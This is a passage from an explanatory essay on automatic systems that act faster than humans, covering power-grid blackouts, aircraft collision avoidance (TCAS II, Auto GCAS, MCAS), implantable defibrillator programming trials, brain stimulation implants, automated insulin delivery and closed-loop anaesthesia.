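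At 16:05 a fourth line, Sammis–Star, tripped although nothing was touching it. The line was heavily overloaded and its voltage was low, so a backup distance relay measured the same low value that a distant short circuit would produce and disconnected the line. Within eight minutes, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

The American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line, Sammis–Star, tripped could have stopped the blackout. Trained staff can make and carry out such a decision in an hour, so speed alone would not have justified automating it. They needed a working alarm, or at least a second alarm to report that the first had failed. After Sammis–Star tripped, the time left to act shrank to minutes and then seconds.

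### Restoring power

Restoring power after the Iberian collapse took hours. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning, nearly 12 hours later, and Spain's at about 04:00, after more than 15. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers began with a few that can start alone, a procedure known as a black start, and with power from France and Morocco. They energised lines from those points and reconnected customers in blocks, keeping supply and demand equal on each island of grid before joining it to the next.

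According to Power Magazine, attempts to restart electrical islands from within failed in regions including Galicia, Levante and Andalucía, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Some black-start units would not start, and solar plants that nobody could control remotely upset the balance on islands too small to absorb the change.

People had to agree on almost every step of the restoration, and many could not reach each other. The grid operators' telephone systems kept working, but those of local network companies and power stations failed, so the operators were partly cut off from staff whose help they needed. Coordination often limits the response in other emergencies too. Faster relays would not have shortened the restoration, though better automatic control of the solar plants might have kept some islands stable. The panel recommends that operators and the most important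 power stations have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public network, and that they practise restoration together at least every three years.

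## Automatic collision avoidance in aircraft

Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close at a quarter of a nautical mile per second. From ten nautical miles apart, they would collide in 40 seconds, which is enough time for a trained pilot to carry out a prepared response. A fighter diving at a hillside may have less than a second left to start a successful recovery. In the airliner, a computer works out how to avoid the other aircraft and the pilot usually flies the manoeuvre, while in the fighter the computer flies it too.

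### TCAS II

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which works independently of air traffic control as a last resort. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio. Each reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the system calculates the aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes to arrive.

According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), by the European air traffic organisation, TCAS II decides when to give an alert mainly by time, not distance. In its simplest form, the time to the closest point of approach is:

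τ = r / v

Here r is the distance between the aircraft and v is the speed at which it is shrinking. This works badly when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, a 35-second threshold would allow them to come within 0.6 nautical miles, where a slight turn could cause a collision. TCAS II therefore uses a modified time:

τ = (r − D²/r) / v

D is a safety distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude. The overtaking aircraft now triggers an alert at 1.4 nautical miles, while the alert distance for the two airliners flying head-on rises only slightly, from 8.75 to 8.9 nautical miles.

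If the aircraft are also close in altitude, or soon will be, the crew first gets a traffic advisory, which tells them to look out and get ready. A resolution advisory follows, typically 10 to 15 seconds later, with an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS II calculates how far apart the aircraft would be in each case if the pilot waited five seconds and then accelerated gently to 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the mildest instruction that gives enough. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

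We can calculate the decision window from these figures. The last column below assumes that two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and only one maneuvers.

| Altitude (feet) | Resolution advisory | Separation sought | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 1.4 s |
| 2,350 above ground to 5,000 | 20 s | 300 ft | 6.4 s |
| 5,000–10,000 | 25 s | 350 ft | 9.4 s |
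| 10,000–20,000 | 30 s | 400 ft | 12.4 s |
| 20,000–42,000 | 35 s | 600 ft | 9.4 s |

The assumed five-second pilot response fits within the window in every band except the lowest, where it fits only if both aircraft move, which lengthens the window to 7.4 seconds. Missing the window doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the window ends when the aircraft can no longer reach full separation. Five seconds is a short time to understand traffic, but the pilot doesn't have to, because the traffic advisory has already given some warning and the computer has chosen the manoeuvre.

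### How often pilots comply

Pilots often don't fly the manoeuvre correctly, though. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to examine 1,176 resolution advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. The results varied with the type of advisory and how strictly the researchers graded the response, but in the worst cases pilots responded correctly in only a third of encounters. Some responses improved when the advisory lasted 12 seconds or longer, which suggests that those pilots were merely slow. But pilots frequently failed to follow climb or descend instructions correctly, however long the advisory lasted.

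Crews that followed the instruction ended up further from the other aircraft, while those that did not follow it lost separation. The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, but the rarity of advisories may be one reason. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or roughly one every 7,200 hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year might get one in a decade. Some advisories are also unnecessary, for example when two aircraft quickly approach adjacent cruising levels where they would have levelled off anyway. Airbus has reduced these by making the autopilot slow the aircraft's climb or descent after a traffic advisory.

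### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS II issued an instruction to climb.

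| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS II tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS II tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the equipment's instruction to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was sending them down. The Tupolev kept descending, as did the Boeing, whose crew was following a TCAS II instruction to descend. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

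The Tupolev crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS II and had no clear rule for choosing between them. German investigators later found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Slow reactions didn't cause the collision, since the crew had 36 seconds to respond to TCAS II and had quickly begun to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS II had advised, and he was already attending to another aircraft when the Boeing's crew reported their descent. The Boeing's crew had correctly followed TCAS II, but their descent became dangerous because the Tupolev was also descending, as the controller had instructed. The collision might have been prevented if both crews had followed the same source.

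In *ACAS Safety Letter* (November 2002), Paulson instructed pilots to follow a resolution advisory and tell the controller as soon as possible. The Swiss aviation office (FOCA) states in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must comply immediately even if a controller has told them otherwise. A stall warning still takes precedence. One reason for the rule is that TCAS II has more recent information than the controller. According to EUROCONTROL's guide, TCAS II updates every second, while the ground system that warns controllers updates every 4 to 10 seconds. Controllers who haven't heard about an advisory can still help by telling an aircraft to turn, since TCAS II only gives vertical instructions.

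Engineers also changed the logic. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which the previous version failed to reverse its advice when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, which can happen when one crew follows a controller instead of TCAS. Version 7.1 can reverse the advice in these cases. It became mandatory for most airliners in Europe in December 2015, more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

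### ACAS X and the autopilot

TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and projects the aircraft's paths forward without weighing how likely each future is. Katz (2025) reviews its successor, ACAS X, which takes account of uncertainty about where the aircraft are and what they will do next. Its designers described encounters as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. They gave a collision a very high cost, and an alert or a change of advice a low one. A computer then worked backwards from the closest approach to find the expected cost of each action in each situation:

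Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the situation, a is the advice, C is the immediate cost, and P is the probability that situation s′ comes next. The last term is the cost of the best advice from then on. The model can include the possibility that a pilot responds late or not at all. Engineers do this calculation on the ground, so ACAS X is still fixed logic, and the aircraft only has to look up the answers in a table.

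In February 2025, the European Commission (2025) accepted ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, as an alternative to TCAS II. ACAS Xa still relies on the pilot to follow its advice, so better advice alone won't fix poor compliance.

Airbus has connected TCAS II to the autopilot to improve compliance with its advisories. If the autopilot is on, it flies the avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot's approval. The pilot supervises by checking the vertical speed and can take over at any time. According to EUROCONTROL, the automatic manoeuvre must begin within three to five seconds, and the later it begins, the harder the aircraft must accelerate.

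The autopilot's response is barely faster than the one TCAS II assumes from a pilot. Starting after three seconds with the gentlest permitted acceleration gains only about 24 feet over starting after five with the strongest. But a pilot who takes 12 seconds loses 175 feet compared with one who takes five, and a pilot who moves the wrong way loses far more. The autopilot's main benefit is removing these slow and incorrect responses. In September 2021, about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft used the function. In April 2025, it was not yet available with the newer ACAS Xa logic.

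### Auto GCAS

Flying into the ground has caused 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Air Force Magazine. The pilot is often disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. The U.S. Air Force tried six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate didn't change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and other pilots ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can fly the aircraft itself.

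*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) describes how automatic ground collision avoidance works. An onboard computer scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points at each distance. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including the delay before the controls respond, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g and a climb. The computer does not intervene as long as that path clears the profile, with an allowance for errors. When the path is about to touch the profile, the computer flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

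The system triggers based on the time left before a recovery would fail, which engineers call available reaction time. A fixed trigger altitude would work badly because the height needed to recover depends on the dive angle. For a fighter flying at 250 metres per second, a 5 g pull-up needs about 210 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and 800 metres from a 60-degree one, excluding height lost during the roll. A trigger at 800 metres would interrupt many shallow dives that were still safe, and one at 210 metres would be much too late for the steep dive.

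Accounts differ on how long Auto GCAS waits before acting. Aviation Today cites Billie Flynn, a test pilot at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, for a figure of 1.5 seconds. But Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that 1.5 seconds was about as close to impact as test pilots were willing to get. The team therefore set the system to act later, when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time remain. The Air Force's figure is the better one to use, because Skoog also gives 1.5 seconds as a limit for planned test runs, not as the trigger.

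This gap leaves the pilot with almost full authority. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will nearly always pull up with at least 1.5 seconds left, so the computer doesn't need to act. If the pilot still hasn't pulled up with 0.8 seconds left, something is probably wrong. The factory's delayed stop also relied on a lack of response, but Auto GCAS doesn't need to prompt the pilot, because the pilot's normal flying shows whether they are responding. Waiting does little harm as long as the recovery still works, but it requires accurate navigation and maps, and the test team measured how much error each part of the system contributed.

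Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, in another F-16, saw the aircraft dive and repeatedly radioed him to recover. The instructor understood the problem in time but could not fix it. With less than four seconds to impact, the collision avoidance system rolled the student's aircraft upright and put it into a climb. A conscious pilot can also help the system. The first one it saved pulled 7 g and recovered faster than the system would have alone.

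An AFRL account written before the summer of 2022 reports 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. No newer official count was found, so the total may now be higher.

### Why avoiding nuisance came before saving the aircraft

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version for civil aircraft, explains that preventing collisions comes last because pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, which leaves them unprotected. An unnecessary pull-up could also distract or disorient the pilot.

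Suppose one system prevents 99% of ground collisions but annoys pilots so much that half of them switch it off, while another prevents 95% and everyone leaves it on. Across the fleet, the first prevents about 50% of collisions and the second 95%. Interference is also more disruptive in a fighter than in most aircraft, because fighter pilots may need to fly low, dive at a target or stay close to another aircraft. The designers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

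The system is designed first to do no harm, because a false activation can kill. If it can't confirm that its sensor readings are correct, it switches itself off, even though staying on might have prevented some crashes.

### MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system with much weaker safeguards. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle acceptably and much like older models. MCAS pushed the nose down in those conditions by moving the horizontal tail. Nobody had shown that pilots reacted too slowly to fly the aircraft without it.

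MCAS took its reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading soon after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used their trim switches to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

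| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Recovery path about to meet the ground | High reading from one sensor |
| Action | One brief recovery | Up to about ten seconds, then again |
| Afterwards | Pilot has control, in a climb | Tail still set to push the nose down |
| Override | Pilot can disable the system | Pilot must diagnose the fault and cut off electric trim |

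Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots to stop a false activation of MCAS. According to a U.S. congressional investigation, federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Four seconds is little more than reaction time, and the real crews also needed time to work out what was wrong. The faulty sensor set off several other warnings, including a false stall warning, and the manuals given to airlines before the first crash didn't describe MCAS.

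The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them find the switches that cut off the electric trim. An override like this is of little use if it also removes the practical means of undoing what the machine has done. The Ethiopian crew also cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS acted again.

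Boeing's changes made MCAS more like Auto GCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Any one of these changes might have prevented the crashes without requiring pilots to react faster.

### Civil aircraft

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study sponsored by the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out how light aircraft could get a similar system. The 737 MAX taught them that showing a system prevents crashes is not enough, because it may also cause some. They propose judging it by a risk ratio:

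risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

Suppose 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system. With it, 10 still crash in situations it can't handle, 5 crash because a recovery fails, and 2 crash because of a false activation. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 17/100, or 0.17. A ratio above 1 would mean the system caused more crashes than it prevented.

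The proposed system would connect to the aircraft's existing autopilot, which would keep its own limits on how fast it can move the controls. A wrong command could therefore cause only a moderate manoeuvre, and the pilot could disconnect the system. The proposal would allow failures that create a risk of collision no more than once in 10,000 flight hours near airports and once in 100,000 in cruise.

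Safety would still depend heavily on the pilot. If pilots near airports failed to disconnect the system in time in one false activation out of ten, it could cause one crash per 100,000 hours there. For comparison, American general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours from all causes in 2019. LeClair and colleagues propose suppressing most activations during take-off and landing, which would reduce this risk. But before regulators rely on the disconnect button, they should test how quickly ordinary pilots recognise a false activation, both in cloud and in clear weather.

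Light aircraft can't wait as long as an F-16 to start an automatic recovery. Their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and many of their pilots have much less training. LeClair and colleagues consider activation with 4 to 10 seconds of available reaction time acceptable for a disoriented civilian pilot. Many alert pilots could still recover in that time, so their lack of response is weaker evidence that they need help. A light aircraft climbs poorly but can turn tightly, so the FAA VAIL Project adds climbing turns to the left and right to the straight climb. These extra escape routes allow a later trigger, because the computer can wait until the last of the three is about to fail.

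Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested NASA's software for light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it prevented 98.5% of collisions. But when they checked it against more than 8,000 real flights, they found it would have activated unnecessarily in over 30% of them, especially around airports, for example when pilots practised landings.

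Those flights totaled a little over 3,000 hours. At the 2019 rate, we would expect about 0.03 fatal accidents of any kind in that time, compared with about 2,400 flights with an unnecessary activation. Pilots would soon switch such a system off. Hook and colleagues conclude that the system needs further tuning. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in their test flights, but they flew only 61 hours.

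Large airliners may take longer still to adopt automatic ground avoidance. In 2018 Boeing told Aviation Today that it saw no customer interest in the technology and no economic or safety benefit, and that it wanted pilots to keep full control during avoidance manoeuvres. A source at Airbus said the company had looked into the idea but was not actively pursuing it. Airline pilots also fly with a colleague and usually get terrain warnings much earlier than a diving fighter pilot would, so the case for taking the controls from them is weaker. The case is strongest when a pilot is flying alone and may be unable to respond.

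## Medical devices that act without a clinician

A person in ventricular fibrillation needs urgent help. The heart's lower chambers, the ventricles, quiver instead of pumping, and the person usually loses consciousness within about ten seconds. An electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. Doctors treat people at high risk with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a small device wired to the heart that automatically determines whether to give a shock.

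Every minute without a shock makes survival less likely, though estimates differ on how much. *LDIAED*, a paper on software for portable defibrillators, gives survival rates of about 90% for a shock within the first minute, 50% at five minutes and 10% at nine to eleven. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, found a slower decline among 3,723 Dutch patients whose collapse was witnessed. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock reduced the chance of leaving hospital alive by about 6%, so ten extra minutes would nearly halve it. One likely reason for the slower decline is that 84% of these patients received CPR, which keeps some blood moving, before the ambulance arrived.

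*Estimation of Health and Economic Benefits of a Small Automatic External Defibrillator* reports that in one Minnesota county, the first shock for cardiac arrest came an average of 5.7 minutes after the emergency call in patients who survived and 6.6 minutes in those who died. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) can deliver a shock in about ten seconds. That is too little time to get a clinician's approval, and an unconscious patient can't approve the shock.

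### How an implanted defibrillator decides

In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe how their employer's devices detect tachycardia. The ICD measures the time between heartbeats and keeps the ten latest intervals. If eight of them are shorter than a set limit, it starts a timer. The timer runs while at least six of the latest ten are short, and otherwise resets.

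When the timer runs out, the device can check whether the rhythm comes from the ventricles. Exercise and disorders of the upper chambers also make the heart race, but they rarely call for a shock. A gradual start suggests exercise, and irregular beats suggest atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers. The device can also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored recording of the patient's normal beat.

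For some rhythms, the ICD first tries antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses that can interrupt a fast rhythm without a shock. Otherwise it charges a capacitor and shocks the heart. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which charging took a median of 3.3 seconds, though charging for a full-strength shock can take longer. At 200 beats per minute, eight beats take 2.4 seconds, so with a one-second timer and the median charging time, the shock comes after about 6.7 seconds.

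All of this follows fixed rules. Clinicians choose the heart rates, timers and order of treatments, and review the device's recordings of each episode afterwards.

For about 25 years, doctors set implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) to act as quickly as possible. According to an expert consensus from four heart-rhythm societies (Wilkoff 2016), they did so because the first patients had all survived a cardiac arrest, many doctors doubted that the devices would work, and fibrillation becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Early ICDs also didn't store recordings of the heart's signals, so doctors underestimated how often the devices gave needless shocks.

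Later evidence suggested that many treatments were unnecessary. In one group of patients, 34% of fast ventricular rhythms ended by themselves while the device was charging (Mastenbroek et al.). In two large trials, ICDs treated two to three times as many dangerous rhythms as there were sudden cardiac arrests among similar patients without an ICD. At least half of those treatments were therefore probably for rhythms that would not have killed the patient.

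### The MADIT-RIT trial

MADIT-RIT tested whether an ICD, which has to act fast, should act as fast as possible. The trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients with weak hearts but no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms to one of three ways of programming the device, and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) gives the settings and results. The first three rows show how long the device waited before treating a rhythm it had detected.

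| | Conventional (514 patients) | High-rate (500) | Delayed (486) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment, monitoring only | 60 s |
| 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Hazard ratio (95% interval) | – | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |
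| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

The hazard ratio of 0.21 means that at any given time, patients in the high-rate group were about a fifth as likely as those in the conventional group to have their first inappropriate therapy. Therapy was inappropriate if it treated a rhythm that did not come from the ventricles.

Most of the therapy avoided was pacing. Inappropriate shocks fell from 4% of patients to 2% in the high-rate group and 3% in the delayed group, which could be due to chance. Appropriate therapy also fell, from 22% of patients to 9% and 6% respectively. Many genuine ventricular rhythms had evidently stopped before the device acted, and patients fainted no more often, so the wait seems to have done them little harm.

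The results on deaths are less certain. The percentages correspond to about 34, 16 and 21 deaths, so a few more or fewer would change the ratios noticeably, and the confidence interval for the delayed group just includes 1, which means no difference. The high-rate devices differed from the conventional ones mainly in which rhythms they treated, since they waited only 1.5 seconds longer above 200 beats per minute. The trial's best evidence of fewer deaths, which comes from the high-rate group, therefore supports leaving slower rhythms untreated more than it supports waiting longer to treat.

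The delayed devices still acted quickly on the most dangerous rhythms. At 300 beats per minute, with 3.3 seconds for charging, they would deliver a shock after about 7.4 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds for the conventional devices. At 200 beats per minute, the times would be 17.7 and 6.7 seconds. Most of the added delay came at slower rates, where the heart was more likely to recover and the patient was in less immediate danger.

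### Later trials and guidelines

Researchers still disagree about why patients who receive less treatment might live longer. In a follow-up analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found that the risk of death was 2.6 times as high in patients who had received inappropriate therapy and 6.3 times as high in those who had received appropriate shocks. The treatment may have harmed them, but patients with failing hearts also have more dangerous rhythms, so a shock may only be a sign of how ill someone is.

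*Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shock prevention does not reduce mortality* reviewed 17 randomised trials and reached the conclusion in its title. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled six studies with 7,687 patients and found 30% lower mortality with settings that reduced treatment, or 26% lower in the four randomised trials alone. The second review is more informative about device settings because the first also set out to include drugs and surgical procedures, which carry their own risks. However, the second review's result includes data from MADIT-RIT.

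Of the later trials, ADVANCE III is the most useful check because its 1,902 patients included people who had already had a dangerous rhythm. Devices in one group waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 before treating, and devices in the other waited for 18 out of 24, which is about 9 seconds against 5.4 at 200 beats per minute. The longer wait reduced treatments and hospital stays but not deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients* (2014) suggests that the two trials may differ on deaths because they used different delays. Patients with the longer wait also fainted from abnormal rhythms somewhat more often, 3.1 times per 100 patient-years against 1.9. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

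Wilkoff reports a consensus that now gives its strongest recommendation to waiting at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before treatment. The consensus also advises against treating rates below a limit of 185 to 200 beats per minute in patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm. It acknowledges that nobody has directly tested waits longer than 2.5 seconds at rates above 250 beats per minute.

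Some patients have since come to harm with the recommended settings. The *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) revised the detailed advice for each manufacturer but kept the general approach. It notes that a device records in detail its failure to treat a deadly rhythm, but patients never find out that they avoided a needless shock. Doctors who relied only on the recorded failures would gradually set the devices to act too fast again.

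*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes involving the patient in the decision to shock through a phone app. This could work only as human supervision, because an unconscious patient can't answer. A patient who is awake and has the phone within reach could use the extra seconds to stop a needless shock.

### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

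Some implants react faster than a defibrillator, although it is less clear that they need to. The RNS System, which American regulators approved in 2013, records electrical activity at one or two places in the brain where a patient's seizures begin. When it detects a pattern a clinician has selected, it responds within a fraction of a second with a brief burst of stimulation. It may do this hundreds of times a day, mostly for activity the patient never notices and that might not have become a seizure.

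In the main trial, published in 2011, surgeons implanted the device in 191 people whose seizures had continued despite medication. For 12 weeks, the device stimulated the brain in half of them and only recorded in the rest, and patients did not know which group they were in. Seizures fell by 37.9% in the first group and 17.3% in the second. Among patients followed for nine years, the median reduction was 75%, although by then there was no comparison group.

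The implant's benefit grows slowly over years, which suggests that repeated stimulation gradually changes the brain. If the implant worked mainly by stopping each seizure as it began, most of the benefit should appear once clinicians had found the right settings. In 2019, Vasileios Kokkinos and colleagues examined recordings from 11 patients and found lasting changes in the seizure patterns of those who improved. Immediate interruption of seizures did not predict improvement.

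Another implant stimulates the thalamus, deep in the brain, on a fixed schedule, typically one minute on and five minutes off. It doesn't detect anything, yet its patients had a median 75% reduction in seizures after seven years. No trial has compared it directly with the RNS System, and the two devices suit somewhat different patients. Still, the RNS System's fast response may matter less than its designers expected. Clinicians set what the RNS System detects and how strongly it stimulates, and they revise both settings after reviewing months of recordings.

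### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes in the brain to relieve the stiffness, slowness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. Conventional devices stimulate continuously at a strength that a clinician sets. Adaptive devices adjust the strength in response to beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to increase when medication wears off and movement becomes difficult.

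Adaptive deep brain stimulators respond to beta activity in two ways. In the single-threshold mode, according to *Could adaptive deep brain stimulation treat freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease?*, the device estimates beta activity every 100 milliseconds, usually waits 200 to 500 milliseconds once it exceeds the threshold, and then takes about 250 milliseconds to change the stimulation, so the whole response takes less than a second. In the dual-threshold mode, the device keeps beta activity between two limits by changing the stimulation over minutes, roughly following the effect of each dose of medication.

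The ADAPT-PD trial used both modes in people who already had continuous stimulation. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that 68 people enrolled and 30 took part in a randomised comparison of the two modes. In results published in 2025, 91% of participants in the slow mode and 79% in the fast mode met the trial's goal for time spent moving well without troublesome involuntary movements. Participants knew when they had changed from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which may have influenced their reports. The trial provides no evidence that responding in under a second works better than responding over minutes.

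The fast mode seems better suited to freezing of gait, in which a person's feet suddenly stop moving, because an episode may last only seconds. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, a version designed for this problem improved walking, but no more than continuous stimulation did.

Adaptive stimulation also requires more work from clinicians at the start. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* reports on eight patients who tried the slow mode at home, six of whom chose to keep it. Their clinicians first had to find a usable brain signal and set the thresholds, and electrical interference sometimes made the device adjust the stimulation wrongly. Nobody could adjust the stimulation by hand all day, but a ten-minute delay in adjusting it would usually cause discomfort, not lasting harm.

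### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, so they have to replace it continually. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, which damages the body over years, or within days if insulin stops altogether. An overdose can cause seizures or unconsciousness within an hour or so. An automated system reads a glucose sensor under the skin, usually every five minutes, predicts how the level will change, and adjusts an insulin pump.

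A person who is awake has time to make these decisions. If their glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute, it will reach 54, which doctors consider seriously low, in 33 minutes. If the next reading is five minutes away and sugar takes 15 minutes to work, they have 13 minutes to decide to eat something.

The decisions are hard to keep up with because they continue day and night. A reading every five minutes means 288 decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 2.4 hours, and 96 of them would fall within an eight-hour night.

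*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a 2023 trial by Wadwa and colleagues that followed 102 children aged two to five for 13 weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 68 to an automated system and 34 to standard care with a pump or injections. Time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with automation and from 54.9% to 55.9% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day. Both groups had continuous glucose sensors, so all the parents had the same kind of information, but they could not act on it as persistently as the automated system did, particularly overnight, when trials of these systems usually find the largest gains.

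Recent trials in adults with type 2 diabetes found even larger effects. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that time with glucose in range rose by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 people on dialysis spent 52.8% of the time in range with a fully automated system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. Some of that difference may have arisen because participants couldn't see their sensor readings during conventional treatment. Most said they spent less time managing their diabetes with the automated system. The only severe episode of low glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm wasn't running.

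A faster algorithm would do little to improve an automated insulin pump. Injected insulin typically takes about an hour to reach its full effect, so reading the glucose sensor every minute instead of every five would remove at most four minutes from a much longer delay. Knowing about a meal in advance helps more, so many systems still ask users to enter what they are about to eat. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. If glucose falls too low, it can stop delivering more, but the person or a parent has to provide the sugar. Clinicians help set the starting doses and targets, and review weeks of data at a time.

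### Closed-loop anaesthesia

During an operation, an anaesthetist is in the room and can change a dose within seconds. In closed-loop anaesthesia, a computer adjusts the flow of a drug, usually propofol, to hold a measure of brain activity near a target. A common measure is the bispectral index, which runs from 0 to 100. The usual target during surgery is between 40 and 60.

When a computer controls the dose of propofol, its reaction time hardly matters because the rest of the loop is slow. In 2006, researchers in Munich fed artificial signals to three commercial anaesthesia monitors and found that they took between 14 and 155 seconds to show a change. Propofol then needs a minute or two to reach its full effect on the brain. An anaesthetist who takes five seconds to respond adds little delay to a loop that already takes minutes.

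Closed-loop control still keeps patients closer to the target. In a French trial of 164 patients, also published in 2006, the index stayed between 40 and 60 for 89% of the time with automatic control and 70% with manual control. The results also varied less from patient to patient. A computer can make small corrections throughout a three-hour operation, which reduces the workload of an anaesthetist who also has to watch blood pressure, breathing and blood loss.

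It is less certain whether steadier readings help patients. In a 2020 trial, 90 patients aged 60 or over received either manual care or care from three automatic systems, which controlled anaesthesia, fluids and breathing. The automated group did slightly better on a short cognitive test a week later, but the trial was small and couldn't show which system helped.

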